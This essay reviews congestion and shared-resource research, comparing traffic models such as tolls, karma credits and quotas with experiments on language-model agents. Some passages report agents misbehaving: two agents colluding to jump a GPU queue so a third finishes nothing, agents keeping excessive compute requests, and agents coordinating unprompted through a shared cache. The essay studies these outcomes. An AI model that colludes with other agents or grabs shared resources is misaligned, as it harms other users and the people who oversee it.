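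The title of the paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, suggests that smarter models caused this, but the language models do very little in the experiment. A model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Johnson's program, which knows the number of slots, adds up the probabilities the model gives to numbers that would fit. The result, f, is a forecast that there will be room. The program then sets

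chance of trying = p · f + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is a "disposition" that Johnson assigns. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. Adaptation changes p and leaves the model as it was. The groups come from rules about loyalty and defection that are also part of the program, and Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form groups without them.

The seven starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they average 1/2. If the models make similar forecasts, the formula then gives agents an average 1/2 chance of trying, whatever the forecast is. About half the agents try, whether there is one slot or six. About half would also try if each agent tossed a fair coin, and it is easy to calculate how often coin-tossing agents would overload the system.

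| Slots | Overload if each agent tries with probability slots/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coins do worse than the simplest population when there are up to three slots and better when there are four or more, which is the same crossover Johnson found. With one slot, they would cause overload 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% Johnson measured for the most sophisticated population. The main result can therefore occur without intelligence or tribes, and follows largely from the choice of dispositions.

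The comparison also favours the simplest population when slots are scarce, because its designer used the number of slots to set its probability, while the language models are never given that number. When slots are plentiful, the sophisticated populations avoid overload partly by leaving slots empty. With six slots, the coin-tossers would leave an average of 2.5 unused.

Johnson recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations run identical cheap software. That is reasonable if the software is given the numbers of cars and stations and uses them to set each car's probability of trying to charge. But the experiment compares different programs wrapped around similar models, so it doesn't show that more intelligent agents would do worse.

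### Larger models in the same game

Johnson cites the companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, as evidence that larger models do worse. With four agents and two slots, that study found overload rates of 72.5% for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. Unlike Johnson's agents, these models made the decision themselves and knew the number of agents and slots.

But the study varied several things at once across its 43 runs, including the agents' personalities and how much randomness the researchers added to their choices. It warns that this may have distorted the comparison, and it gives no margins of error. In groups of three larger models competing for one slot, overload ranged from 25% with a cautious personality to 89% with an optimistic one, so a slightly different mix of personalities could account for the whole gap between large and small models.

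Another of the study's results is also hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. The study groups agents by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with larger models fall into a type that contributed to overload in only 21% of rounds on average. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so if those runs were overloaded 72.5% of the time, their agents should have contributed to overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

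The study's "tribes" are these statistical types. Agents of the same type often came from separate runs and never met. An agent's type also depends partly on its assigned personality. For example, 73% of the agents with an optimistic prompt belonged to the type that made the most requests.

The evidence that more capable models crowd a resource more is therefore weak. In the two-road experiment, reasoning helped one model and hurt another, and the slot games gave no evidence of a more general rule.

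### Five agents that always gain by asking for more

In the experiments so far, agents could have helped themselves by choosing differently. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a server on which they can't. Five agents share 20 units of computing power, and each requests between two and eight. If the requests add up to 20 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. If the total is higher, each agent receives

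request × (20 / total requests)².

If the five agents each ask for four units, they use the server fully. But if one asks for eight while the others ask for four, it gets 5.6 and they get 2.8 each. Asking for eight is an agent's best choice whatever the others do, but if all five do it, they get two each and half of the server's capacity is lost. This is a social dilemma like Pigou's narrow road, but worse, because crowding also reduces capacity, as it can in a gridlocked city centre.

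The study ran the game with three sets of instructions. Agents were told to put their own work first, to put staying within the limit first, or to pursue both goals without a ranking. Requests exceeded the limit under all three, but by less when agents weren't told to put their own work first. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to others to cut back, even after reading how much power everyone had lost. Each version ran for only five rounds, with three repetitions, so the differences between them are uncertain.

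### Hundreds of agents running written strategies

Willis and colleagues studied dilemmas with far more agents by asking language models for strategies instead of individual moves. A model first describes a strategy in plain language and then turns it into a short program, which plays all 20 rounds. Each strategy takes only a couple of model calls, and a developer could inspect the program before using it. But the agent can't rethink its approach during the game.

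Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in all for three games. Half came from prompts asking for selfish behaviour and half from prompts asking for behaviour that benefits the group.

In the first game, players can put one unit into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each player does better by keeping the unit, so the game is a social dilemma, like choosing between driving and taking the bus.

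In the second game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players each give up one. No player gains by changing their choice alone when exactly half contribute or when nobody does, so both outcomes are equilibria. A group in which nobody contributes is stuck in the worse one, like commuters who would all benefit from a bus line that runs only if half of them use it.

In the third game, players harvest a stock that grows back completely if everyone takes a modest share but disappears for good if everyone takes the maximum even once. The nearest equivalent in traffic is heavy lorries wearing out a road faster than crews can mend it.

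Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either selfish or group-minded. After every set of games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy someone who had done better. The table shows the population after 2,000 such steps. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
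|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| Half must contribute | 57% | 82% | 23% | 91% |
| Renewable stock | 91% | 44% | 15% | 81% |

In groups of 64, cooperation almost disappeared. The 23% in the second game is about what a group gets if nobody contributes. Small groups did better, probably because four group-minded users sometimes meet by chance and earn so much that others copy them. Payoffs in the pot game also change with group size, since a player gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

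The rule that users copy success is an assumption, and it matters as much here as it did for the simulated commuters who took up driving by copying whoever got to work fastest. The results show what happens if users follow this rule, but not how many would choose selfish agents in the first place.

Group-minded strategies didn't always produce good results either. In the third game, groups of 64 using only Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare, while the equivalent Claude and GPT groups did well. A developer could catch this kind of weakness before release by testing a model's strategies in large groups.

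### Draining a shared energy reserve

Strategies written in advance can't react to a shortage their author didn't foresee. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models decide in every round how much electricity to take from a shared reserve. Four copies of one model each run a household that has spare solar power by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Each household's own surplus covers 7.25 kWh, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh across all four. The households can take the missing power from the reserve, buy it from the grid or switch something off. The models are instructed to keep their own household's power on, and they also learn that heavy use can shrink the reserve's future capacity.

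The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it gains

r · S · (1 − S/60),

where S is the amount stored and r is the rate of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and changed r, so that demand ranged from 80% to 120% of the largest possible daily gain. The table shows how far the reserve was below the half-full level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs.

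| Demand as % of largest daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The models kept the reserve healthy as long as the daily gain could cover demand, but drained it when demand was higher. At 120%, the reserve was nearly empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

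At 120%, the reserve declines slowly at first. Its largest daily gain is about 9.2 kWh, so taking the full 11 kWh reduces it by only 1.8 kWh in the first round. But a smaller reserve gains less, and by the eighth round the same demand reduces it by 4.7 kWh. Without any saving, the reserve would run out in the tenth round. With the models, it lasted 14 to 20 rounds on average, so they evidently saved or contributed something, though not enough to keep it from running out.

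To keep the reserve half full, the households would have had to save those 1.8 kWh every night, less than 5% of what they use. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even households that cared only about their own supply would keep it half full if each round counted for 95% as much as the one before. If each round counted for 90%, they would drain the reserve about as badly as the models did. So self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. The models acted like impatient users, but poor planning or misunderstanding how the reserve renews itself could produce the same pattern.

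The paper calls the outcome self-defeating, but the damage within the 24 rounds was modest. In its benchmark calculations, switching off 1 kWh costs half as much as buying it from the grid. Saving 1.8 kWh a night would therefore have cost about as much over the whole run as buying 22 kWh. The households instead bought between 17 and 40 kWh on average, and also bore the cost of anything they had switched off. Most of the harm from an empty reserve would have come after the run ended. The households didn't know when the run would end, so this doesn't excuse them, but a longer run would be a better test.

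More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall at 120% from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference for the other two models. A team's shared prepaid computing budget would run down in a similar way, except that leaving more in it doesn't make it grow back faster.

### Two agents that let each other jump the queue

Scarcity can also lead some agents to favour each other at the expense of the rest. In another experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents A, B and C queue for one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Each has a six-hour task and then a four-hour task. The first 20 hours cost $30 an hour and later hours cost $150, which the agents can't afford. An agent that has just finished a task goes to the back of the queue, but it may first move one other agent to the front.

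After its first task, A moved C ahead of B in four of six trials, and it never helped B. C returned the favour in four trials and helped B in the other two. A's stated reasons included gaining an ally and unsettling its rivals without any loss to itself. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, and B finished nothing. The closest road equivalent is two drivers who keep letting each other in while queuing for the last ferry.

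The rules explain much of this apparent collusion. B was already next in line after A's first task, so moving B to the front would have changed nothing. Without any queue-jumping, each agent would have finished its first task after 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours, too few for anyone's second task, so no agent would have completed both. By helping each other, A and C completed two full jobs, the most that 20 hours allow.

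The favouritism was therefore efficient but unfair, and only a record of each agent's results would show the unfairness. Charging $80 for each queue jump ended the alliance. This reduced the number of monopolisation cases counted in the study, but with the fee, only A finished both its tasks.

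## Testing ways to improve the collective outcome

The $80 fee for jumping the GPU queue stopped the favouritism but didn't ease the shortage of cheap hours, so fewer agents finished their work. Researchers need to know which problem a remedy is meant to fix before they test it.

A social dilemma calls for changing what agents pay or what their reward measures. In a coordination failure, agents need different information from one another, or a program that assigns them to resources. When agents deplete a stock, somebody has to limit their total current use.

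A remedy that doesn't fit the problem can make it worse. On the two identical roads, where a trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, each driver adds 80/N minutes to every trip on the same road. A toll equal to the total delay each driver causes would be worth 40 minutes on both roads at an even split, so it would give drivers no reason to prefer either. At a 47:3 split, it would be worth about 75 minutes on the crowded road and 5 on the other. Agents that already switch roads together would then have even more reason to switch, and their swings might grow.

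### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

Suppose drivers pay a toll worth half an hour of their time to use Pigou's narrow road. The travel time plus the toll is then x + 1/2 hours, compared with 1 hour on the wide road. Drivers join the narrow road until x + 1/2 = 1, so half of them use it. The average travel time is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour, which is the system optimum.

This is a marginal-cost toll, a charge equal to the extra cost that one user imposes on all the others. In general it is

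toll = x · t′(x),

where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. On the narrow road that rate is 1, so at the optimum the toll is 1/2.

Drivers gain nothing from the toll until they get the money back. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, while those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour. If the operator divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each receives the equivalent of a quarter of an hour, and everyone's cost falls from 1 to 3/4. In a simulation, the toll should count toward each agent's cost when it chooses a road, but not toward the population's total cost, because it only moves money from one party to another.

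The size of the toll matters too. A toll of τ hours leaves a share 1 − τ of the drivers on the narrow road, and the average travel time is 1 − τ + τ². Half the right toll (τ = 1/4) achieves three-quarters of the possible saving, but double the right toll (τ = 1) empties the narrow road and brings the average back to an hour. A low toll doesn't always help this much. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which an underestimated toll left traffic about as bad as no toll, so it is worth simulating several toll levels.

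In Vickrey's bottleneck model, the toll that removes the queue changes by the minute. For the 60 agents writing news briefings, it would start at zero for the first request, rise to 2.4 points at 9:00 and fall back to zero for the last. Each agent would still lose 2.4 points in total, but the 72 points that the agents used to lose in the queue would become revenue. According to *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022), ideal tolls are hard to calculate and apply in real time, so most existing schemes charge flat rates during certain hours.

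### New York's toll

New York has had such a scheme since 5 January 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) charges most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, or $2.25 overnight. Two highways along the edge are exempt. The first four rows of the table come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), and the last comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026).

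| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | −11% | Baseline from counts in earlier years |
| Miles driven in the zone | −7.1% | 2024 |
| Speed in the zone and on the exempt highways, peak toll hours | +4.6% | 2024 |
| Speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone, weekday mornings | +23% | 2024 |
| Speed in the zone | +11% | Estimate of speeds without the toll |

Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data and estimated what would have happened without the toll by looking at traffic in other large American cities. Their figure is therefore better evidence of the toll's effect than a comparison with the previous year, which includes everything else that changed. The two speed figures also cover somewhat different roads and come from different data, which could explain some of the gap between them.

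The gain in speed shrank from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back once they learned the roads were faster. Speeds stayed above their old level because each tolled trip still costs more than before.

Untolled trips also became faster, with speeds rising by 4% on trips within the zone and by 0.4% to 1.9% on trips entirely outside it. There are so many untolled trips that these small gains make up most of the benefit to drivers. A simulation that included only the tolled zone would miss the gains outside it.

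The second year's results are harder to interpret. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares March to mid-September 2026 with the same period of 2025 and finds 3.4% fewer weekday entries. Yet the city's speed indicator for yellow taxis fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. A count of entries doesn't show how far vehicles drive once inside, or how much road space they have there.

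Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%. Taxis and ride-hailing cars make up more than a third of weekday entries, and their passengers pay only $0.75 or $1.50 a trip. *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) argues that this low charge makes the scheme unfair and relatively ineffective at reducing congestion. If an AI service gave one class of customer a large discount, its use might shift toward those customers in the same way.

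New Yorkers responded in ways that many of the simulations above don't allow. Weekday entries rose only in the hour before the full toll starts at 5 a.m., and they fell most in the two hours after it starts. Bus ridership on routes serving the zone grew by 8% and subway trips into it by 9%, although the MTA notes that subway use was already growing.

A model with fixed demand, like URB's, can only move drivers between routes. If every route to an office in the zone has the same $9 toll, the toll would not change trips to that office in such a model. A model with flexible demand must also count what people lose when they give up a trip. AI agents may similarly run a job at night, use a smaller model or skip a task, and their users may start more jobs as soon as the service speeds up.

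### Rewards that include other drivers' delay

Someone who trains the agents can put the externality into their reward instead of charging money. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, give each automated vehicle the reward

reward = −(own travel time) − β · (marginal cost),

where the marginal cost is the sum, over all other vehicles, of their travel time with this vehicle on the road minus their travel time without it. The weight β sets how much the vehicle cares. With β = 0 it is selfish.

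To measure each automated vehicle's marginal cost, the program repeats the day without that vehicle, keeping the other vehicles' routes and departure times the same. In Ingolstadt, 40% of 1,035 vehicles were automated and trained for 10,000 simulated days, which required about 4.1 million of these counterfactual runs. The human drivers' habits stayed fixed during training, as in URB. The table shows how travel times changed from before automation, averaged over three repetitions.

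| Reward | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| β = 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| β = 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

With β = 0.1, the harm to human drivers fell by about a third. Psarou and colleagues also write that the automated vehicles are better off acting socially, but in Ingolstadt their extra gain was 0.05 percentage points, while the standard deviation between repetitions was about 0.7. The data are more consistent with the automated vehicles losing nothing than with them benefiting. The improvement for human drivers is much larger than its standard deviation of about 0.2.

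Doubling the weight β to 0.2 made traffic slightly worse overall than selfish routing. In theory, raising β towards 1 should bring the fleet closer to the system optimum. At β = 1, a vehicle's choice of route changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes everybody's total travel time, because the run without the vehicle is the same whichever route it takes.

The most likely explanation is that the marginal cost is noisy. It adds up small changes in the trips of 1,034 other vehicles while hundreds of them are trying out routes, and β multiplies the noise along with the signal. At β = 0.1, a vehicle accepts an extra second of travel only if that saves the others more than ten seconds in total, and its own travel time still guides most of its learning. At higher weights, smaller and less reliable differences start to determine its route. The researchers could test this explanation by averaging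 the marginal cost over several simulated days before using it, then checking whether high weights work.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues had limited such noise in their earlier version of the reward by capping the effect on any single driver. They tested that version on the small network where groups of selfish learners had trouble settling on the short route. The vehicles there already have an incentive to stay on that route but need help finding it. The added term helps by making them count the delay they cause when they try the other route. With the MAPPO algorithm, it cut the average trip from 62.0 to 57.7 seconds for automated vehicles and from 64.4 to 51.1 seconds for humans. Changing the reward can therefore also fix a coordination failure that comes from learning.

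To save computation, Psarou, Rams and colleagues also applied the social term only to the vehicles whose routes seemed to affect total travel time most. When they applied it to the top 40% of automated vehicles, the harm to humans was 1.25%, compared with 1.66% under selfish routing and 1.06% when they applied it to all automated vehicles. This took about 40% fewer extra runs than applying it to all of them, counting the 800,000 runs used to identify the top 40%.

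Giving the social reward to only the top 10% of vehicles also made the fleet unequal. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2% shorter. Part of that gap may come from which vehicles the program picked, because a randomly chosen 10% did nearly as well as the rest. Still, an owner who could choose would have no reason to pick the social setting.

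This method depends on a good simulator, because a real fleet can't repeat the same day with one car removed. The operator of an AI service may have an easier task, because it could replay a log of requests without those from one agent and measure how much sooner the other agents would have received their answers.

### Credits for giving way

Tolls favour users with more money. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a mechanism called *karma*, in which users gain points by yielding a resource and lose points by taking it. Users can't sell the points for money. A user who yields when little is at stake has more points to bid when something is urgent.

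*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) sets out general rules. Users can bid up to the number of points they hold. If there are c places, the c highest bidders get them, and each gives up points equal to the lowest winning bid. The system then redistributes these points, and the next round begins.

Suppose two users want the same GPU every day. A user who misses it loses 10 on urgent days, which are one in five, and 1 on other days. If a coin toss decides who gets the GPU, each user loses an average of 1.4 a day. If the GPU goes to whoever is urgent and a coin toss only breaks ties, each user's average loss falls to 0.68, and each still gets the GPU half the time. Real bidding would reduce losses somewhat less, since a user can run out of points during a busy week.

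Elokda and colleagues apply the idea to Vickrey's bottleneck. They divide the road into a fast lane that never has a queue and a slow lane that may. Commuters start with equal karma, bid it each day for a place in the fast lane at a certain time, and share the collected karma every evening. In the model, commuters' long-run average cost is lower than without intervention, and their income doesn't affect their access to the fast lane. In simulations, congestion fell almost as much as under an optimal toll, and it fell further when the team refined the redistribution.

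The operator doesn't have to know when commuters want to arrive or how urgent their trips are, because their bids reflect both. But these results rest on the demanding assumption that commuters bid as they would at equilibrium. Elokda and colleagues concede that the bidding is hard to put into practice and less intuitive than other policies.

In the experiment reported in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), though, people who bid imperfectly still did better than under random allocation, with few exceptions. Food banks already use a similar scheme, in which they bid "shares" for donated food and the shares spent go back to the participants at the end of each day.

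Credits can determine who gets the machines in a shared computing pool. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three users each contribute one machine for three rounds. Users 1 and 2 want two machines in every round. User 3 wants none in the first two rounds and six in the last. A common rule divides the machines in each round as equally as demand allows and ignores earlier rounds.

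| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 and 2, each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

User 3 lent a machine twice and never got it back. If the system records loans, users 1 and 2 each owe user 3 one machine by round 3. User 3 then gets all three machines in the last round, and each user's total is 3.

An existing mechanism for sharing computing resources, which Vuppalapati and colleagues also named Karma, guarantees each user a fixed part of their contribution and offers the rest first to those who have received least. Zahedi and Freeman point out that a user can end up with less than they would have had alone, unless the guarantee covers the whole contribution. Their scheme, LendRecoup, prevents this. On data from a real system, it matched or beat the other schemes on a range of measures of fairness and efficiency.

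But Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no scheme that ignores users' identities can repay lenders in this way, leave no useful machine idle, and ensure that nobody ever gains by misreporting demand. Under LendRecoup, a false report never helps in the current round, but it may help in later rounds. They consider this guarantee relatively weak. It would be weaker still against AI agents that can plan many rounds ahead.

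### Four agents with the same identifier

Prices and credits do little to help copies of one model that decide at the same moment with the same information. Meaningless private numbers helped some models spread out in the two-server game, and warning only a minority of drivers had a similar effect on the two roads. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether an ordinary identifier, the long string of characters that software attaches to an agent or a record, can also help models spread out.

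Four copies of a model each decide whether to take part in a task, without communicating. The group's loss is (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that takes part. If exactly one agent takes part, the loss is 0.007. If each takes part independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 0.056. The prompt has no instruction to choose randomly, but it contains an identifier labelled as the agent's own.

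| What the four prompts contain | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Different random identifiers or numbers | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| The same random identifier | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.385 | 0.368 |

The models tended to take part when their random identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its possible range. This rule works as well as a private lottery when the agents have different random identifiers, but it gives all four the same result when they share one. About nine in ten groups with a shared identifier were unanimous, compared with about one in five if the agents had chosen independently. If all four always acted together and took part a third of the time, the loss would be 0.22, close to what Ezaki and colleagues measured.

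In the third row, nearly every agent took part because the identifiers began with their time of creation, as they do in many systems. These identifiers are all different, but their first digits are the same, and as numbers they currently fall in the lowest 1% of the range. An operator who checked only the average participation rate would notice this problem but miss the one caused by shared identifiers.

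Telling each agent to choose at random and independently of the others helped only partly. Among groups with a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Mixing models may not help, because Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to 91–95% of identifiers at the lower target rates, although GPT-6 Luna followed the identifiers less closely. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

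Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. The numbers should come from ordinary software that draws a fresh one for each decision. But if that software can reach every agent, it can instead assign one of the four to take part, which cuts the loss from about 0.05 to 0.007. Random numbers are most useful when no central program can identify the other agents making the choice.

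### Quotas for a shared reserve

A toll based on current delay does not protect a resource that can be used up, such as the shared energy reserve. No household has to wait while the reserve still has power, so the toll would stay at zero until the reserve was almost empty. A quota limits use before then.

At the highest demand tested, the right quota is below 2.3 kWh a day for each of the four households. The reserve could gain at most about 9.2 kWh a day, or 2.3 per household, so a quota of 2.3 would just keep it half full, at 30 kWh. If anything lowered the reserve to 25 kWh, it would gain only 8.9 a day, less than the households took, and it would shrink faster every day.

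Under the same growth formula, a quota of 2 kWh each would let the reserve recover from any level above about 19 kWh and settle near 41 kWh. Together, the households would have to save or buy 3 kWh a night instead of 1.8. An operator who can measure the reserve could also lower the quota whenever the reserve falls, which would allow more use when it is high. For a prepaid computing budget, an equal weekly share of the monthly total is enough.

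### Knowledge, power and loopholes

The remedies also differ in what they require of the operator and in how users could get round them.

| Remedy | What the operator needs to know | Who can impose it | How users or agents could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | How delay grows with use, and what users will pay to avoid it | Whoever controls access | Pose as a user who pays less |
| Marginal-cost reward | Everyone's delay with and without each agent | Whoever trains the agents | Train their own agents to be selfish |
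| Karma credits | Who has used how much | Whoever runs a resource that the same users need repeatedly | Misreport demand, or open extra accounts to collect credits |
| Private random numbers | The number of agents and the capacities | Whoever writes the prompts | Draw again until the number suits them |
| Assignment by a scheduler | Current demand and capacities | Whoever runs a central program | Overstate urgency |
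| Quota | How fast the stock renews | Whoever owns the stock | Split one user into several |

There is a real risk that users will open several accounts to get a larger share. Elokda and colleagues mention that when China rationed driving by licence plate, wealthy travellers bought additional cars. An extra account with an AI service may cost nothing. Quotas and karma both give each user an allocation, so they require a reliable way to tell users apart. A price per request doesn't, because 100 requests cost the same from one account as from ten.

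An AI agent may ignore a price if its user pays the bill. A test of pricing should therefore check whether the agents change their choices. It should also keep the same agents throughout, unlike SimCo, which replaced bankrupt motorists.

Researchers can also build the loopholes into a test. They could let some agents open more accounts, ignore their random numbers or keep a selfish reward, and raise the share of these agents until the remedy stops working. In one such case from the Ingolstadt runs, a random tenth of the automated vehicles had the social reward and the rest stayed selfish, and the harm to human drivers fell only from 1.66% to 1.60%.

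## Judging whether a traffic result carries over to AI agents

A toll reduces traffic only if drivers respond to it. Traffic researchers know roughly how drivers respond because they have measured it, but AI agents may respond quite differently. Whether a traffic result applies to them depends partly on how they differ from travellers.

| | Simulated travellers | People | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
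| How alike they are | As alike as the modeller makes them | Lasting differences in habits | Often very alike if they share a model and a prompt |
| Where their goals come from | The modeller | Their own needs | The developer's training and the user's instructions |
| How fast they adapt | As fast as the modeller decides | Over days to months | Over thousands of simulated days in reinforcement learning, or at once when a language model's prompt changes |
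| How much wording sways them | Not at all, as a rule | Little, in the two-road game | Sometimes a great deal |
| Whether they act together | Rarely | Rarely on the road | Possibly, through messages, shared files or a common owner |
| Whether their number is fixed | Usually | No, but it changes slowly | No, and it can change within seconds |

### Which traffic conclusions survive

Results that follow from counting alone hold for any agents. For example, an even split between the two identical roads gives an average of 60 minutes no matter who is driving. Results that depend on differences among travellers are much less certain to carry over. The people in the two-road game had lasting and varied habits, which may be why their groups stayed near balance, although Ezaki and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

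Copies of one model don't always act alike, however. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had 22 copies of a language model, all with the same prompt, adjust the speed of 22 cars every half-second on a simulated ring road. The copies kept making different adjustments, and stop-and-go waves formed, as they had when people drove on a similar track in 2008. Each copy saw its own speed and the gap to the car ahead, so their information differed. How much information agents share therefore probably matters as much as whether they share a model.

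The formula for a marginal-cost toll also carries over, because it depends only on how delay grows with use. Estimates of how many users a given price will deter do not carry over, because they are based on the behavior of people spending their own time and money. The user equilibrium carries over only as a reference value, unless each agent pursues its own user's interest.

The speed of adaptation doesn't change where an equilibrium lies, but it may determine whether a population reaches it. In the two-road game, people who saw yesterday's travel times changed roads after 45% of slow trips and 39% of fast ones. GPT-5.4 mini agents changed after 77% and 46%, so a jam moved a much larger share of them at once. Sun and Li point out that classical models of day-to-day route choice have convergence proofs, which are lacking for models in which a language model makes the whole decision. A provider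 may also change a model without changing its name, which could alter a whole population's behavior overnight.

Traffic models usually represent information as numbers, such as travel times, and leave out how a message is worded. In the two-road game, for instance, the rule-based drivers couldn't distinguish the tip alone from the tip with a one-sentence warning, but adding the warning lengthened the language-model agents' average trip by half an hour. A traffic result about information is therefore only a hypothesis about AI agents until someone tests the actual message on them.

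Agents may also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, without knowing that other agents used it. For one model, this happened in 50 of 50 trials, but in one of 50 after the researchers removed an instruction to recheck the workspace before submitting. Agents that share a store or an owner might gain by switching together, so testing them one at a time isn't enough.

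Results that assume a fixed number of users are the least likely to carry over to AI agents. In the bottleneck example, doubling the service's capacity halves each agent's loss from 2.4 points to 1.2 if the number of agents stays at 60. But if users start more agents until the loss returns to 2.4, there will be 120 agents and the total loss will double to 288. The extra agents presumably do useful work, so the added capacity isn't wasted, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any agent.

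### How traffic modellers check their models

Traffic modellers first calibrate a model by adjusting its settings until it reproduces observed traffic. The British Department for Transport's *TAG unit M1.2 Data Sources and Surveys* explains that modellers can't observe many of these settings directly and have to estimate them from samples. Travel surveys, which record where, when and how people travel, are one source. The Texas Department of Transportation's *13.5 Calibration* describes calibration with data from a single representative day.

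Validation then compares the model with data not used for calibration. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) recommends three main comparisons.

| What modellers compare | Target | How often the model should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic across a screenline, an imaginary line that cuts several roads | Within 5% of the count | On about 95% of screenlines |
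| Hourly traffic on a single road | GEH below 5 | In more than 85% of cases |
| Journey time along a route | Within 15%, or one minute if that is more | On more than 85% of routes |

GEH is a measure of error that allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C)),

where M is the modelled traffic per hour and C is the count. A model that puts 1,160 cars on a road where counters recorded 1,000 has a GEH of 4.9. So does a model that puts 155 cars on a road with 100, although it is 55% too high.

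One ordinary day is a weak test of a traffic model, because a model can reproduce it without representing how drivers react to changes. FHWA, the American highway agency, encourages modellers in its 2019 guidelines to cover a range of travel conditions instead of an average day. It also puts more emphasis on where a bottleneck forms, when it starts and how long it lasts. Days with a closed road or a new toll are especially useful to hold back from calibration for testing, since planners mostly use models to predict the effects of changes.

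The Department for Transport says that a model that meets all three targets may still be unfit for its purpose, and that one that misses some may still be usable. It also tells modellers not to make large changes to the table of trips between places just to match the counts. A modeller can match almost any count by adding enough invented trips, but the model will then be bad at predicting where traffic would go if a road closed.

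### Right totals from wrong rules

Standard traffic models assume that all drivers take the quickest route. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) tested this with GPS data from residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul and found that most did not. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* found that only about 28% of observed routes fully matched the quickest route at a user equilibrium. Just as many matched the quickest route on empty roads, so the comparison hardly shows whether drivers take congestion into account. A model with the wrong rule for how drivers choose routes can still get traffic counts about right, because errors in individual routes partly cancel out.

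The two-road game shows why the rule still matters. A model in which everyone tosses a coin would match the all-human groups' average of 62 minutes, even though it leaves out people's lasting habits.

The coin-toss model overestimates travel times when AI agents join the group. If ten of the 20 drivers are agents that all take one road, and the people toss coins, the group's average would be 71 minutes. With 15 agents, it would be 83. In the experiment, the averages were only 62 and 71 minutes because people learned to take the other road.

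It therefore helps to check both a simulation's results and how it produces them. *Modelling Individuals for Simulating Contemporary Mobility Scenarios* (Nguyen, 2024) presents software that records which events in a simulation cause which others and draws these links as a graph. The modeller can then see whether agents chose for the intended reasons. For a language-model agent, such a graph could show which prompt led to which choice, but not why the model made that choice.

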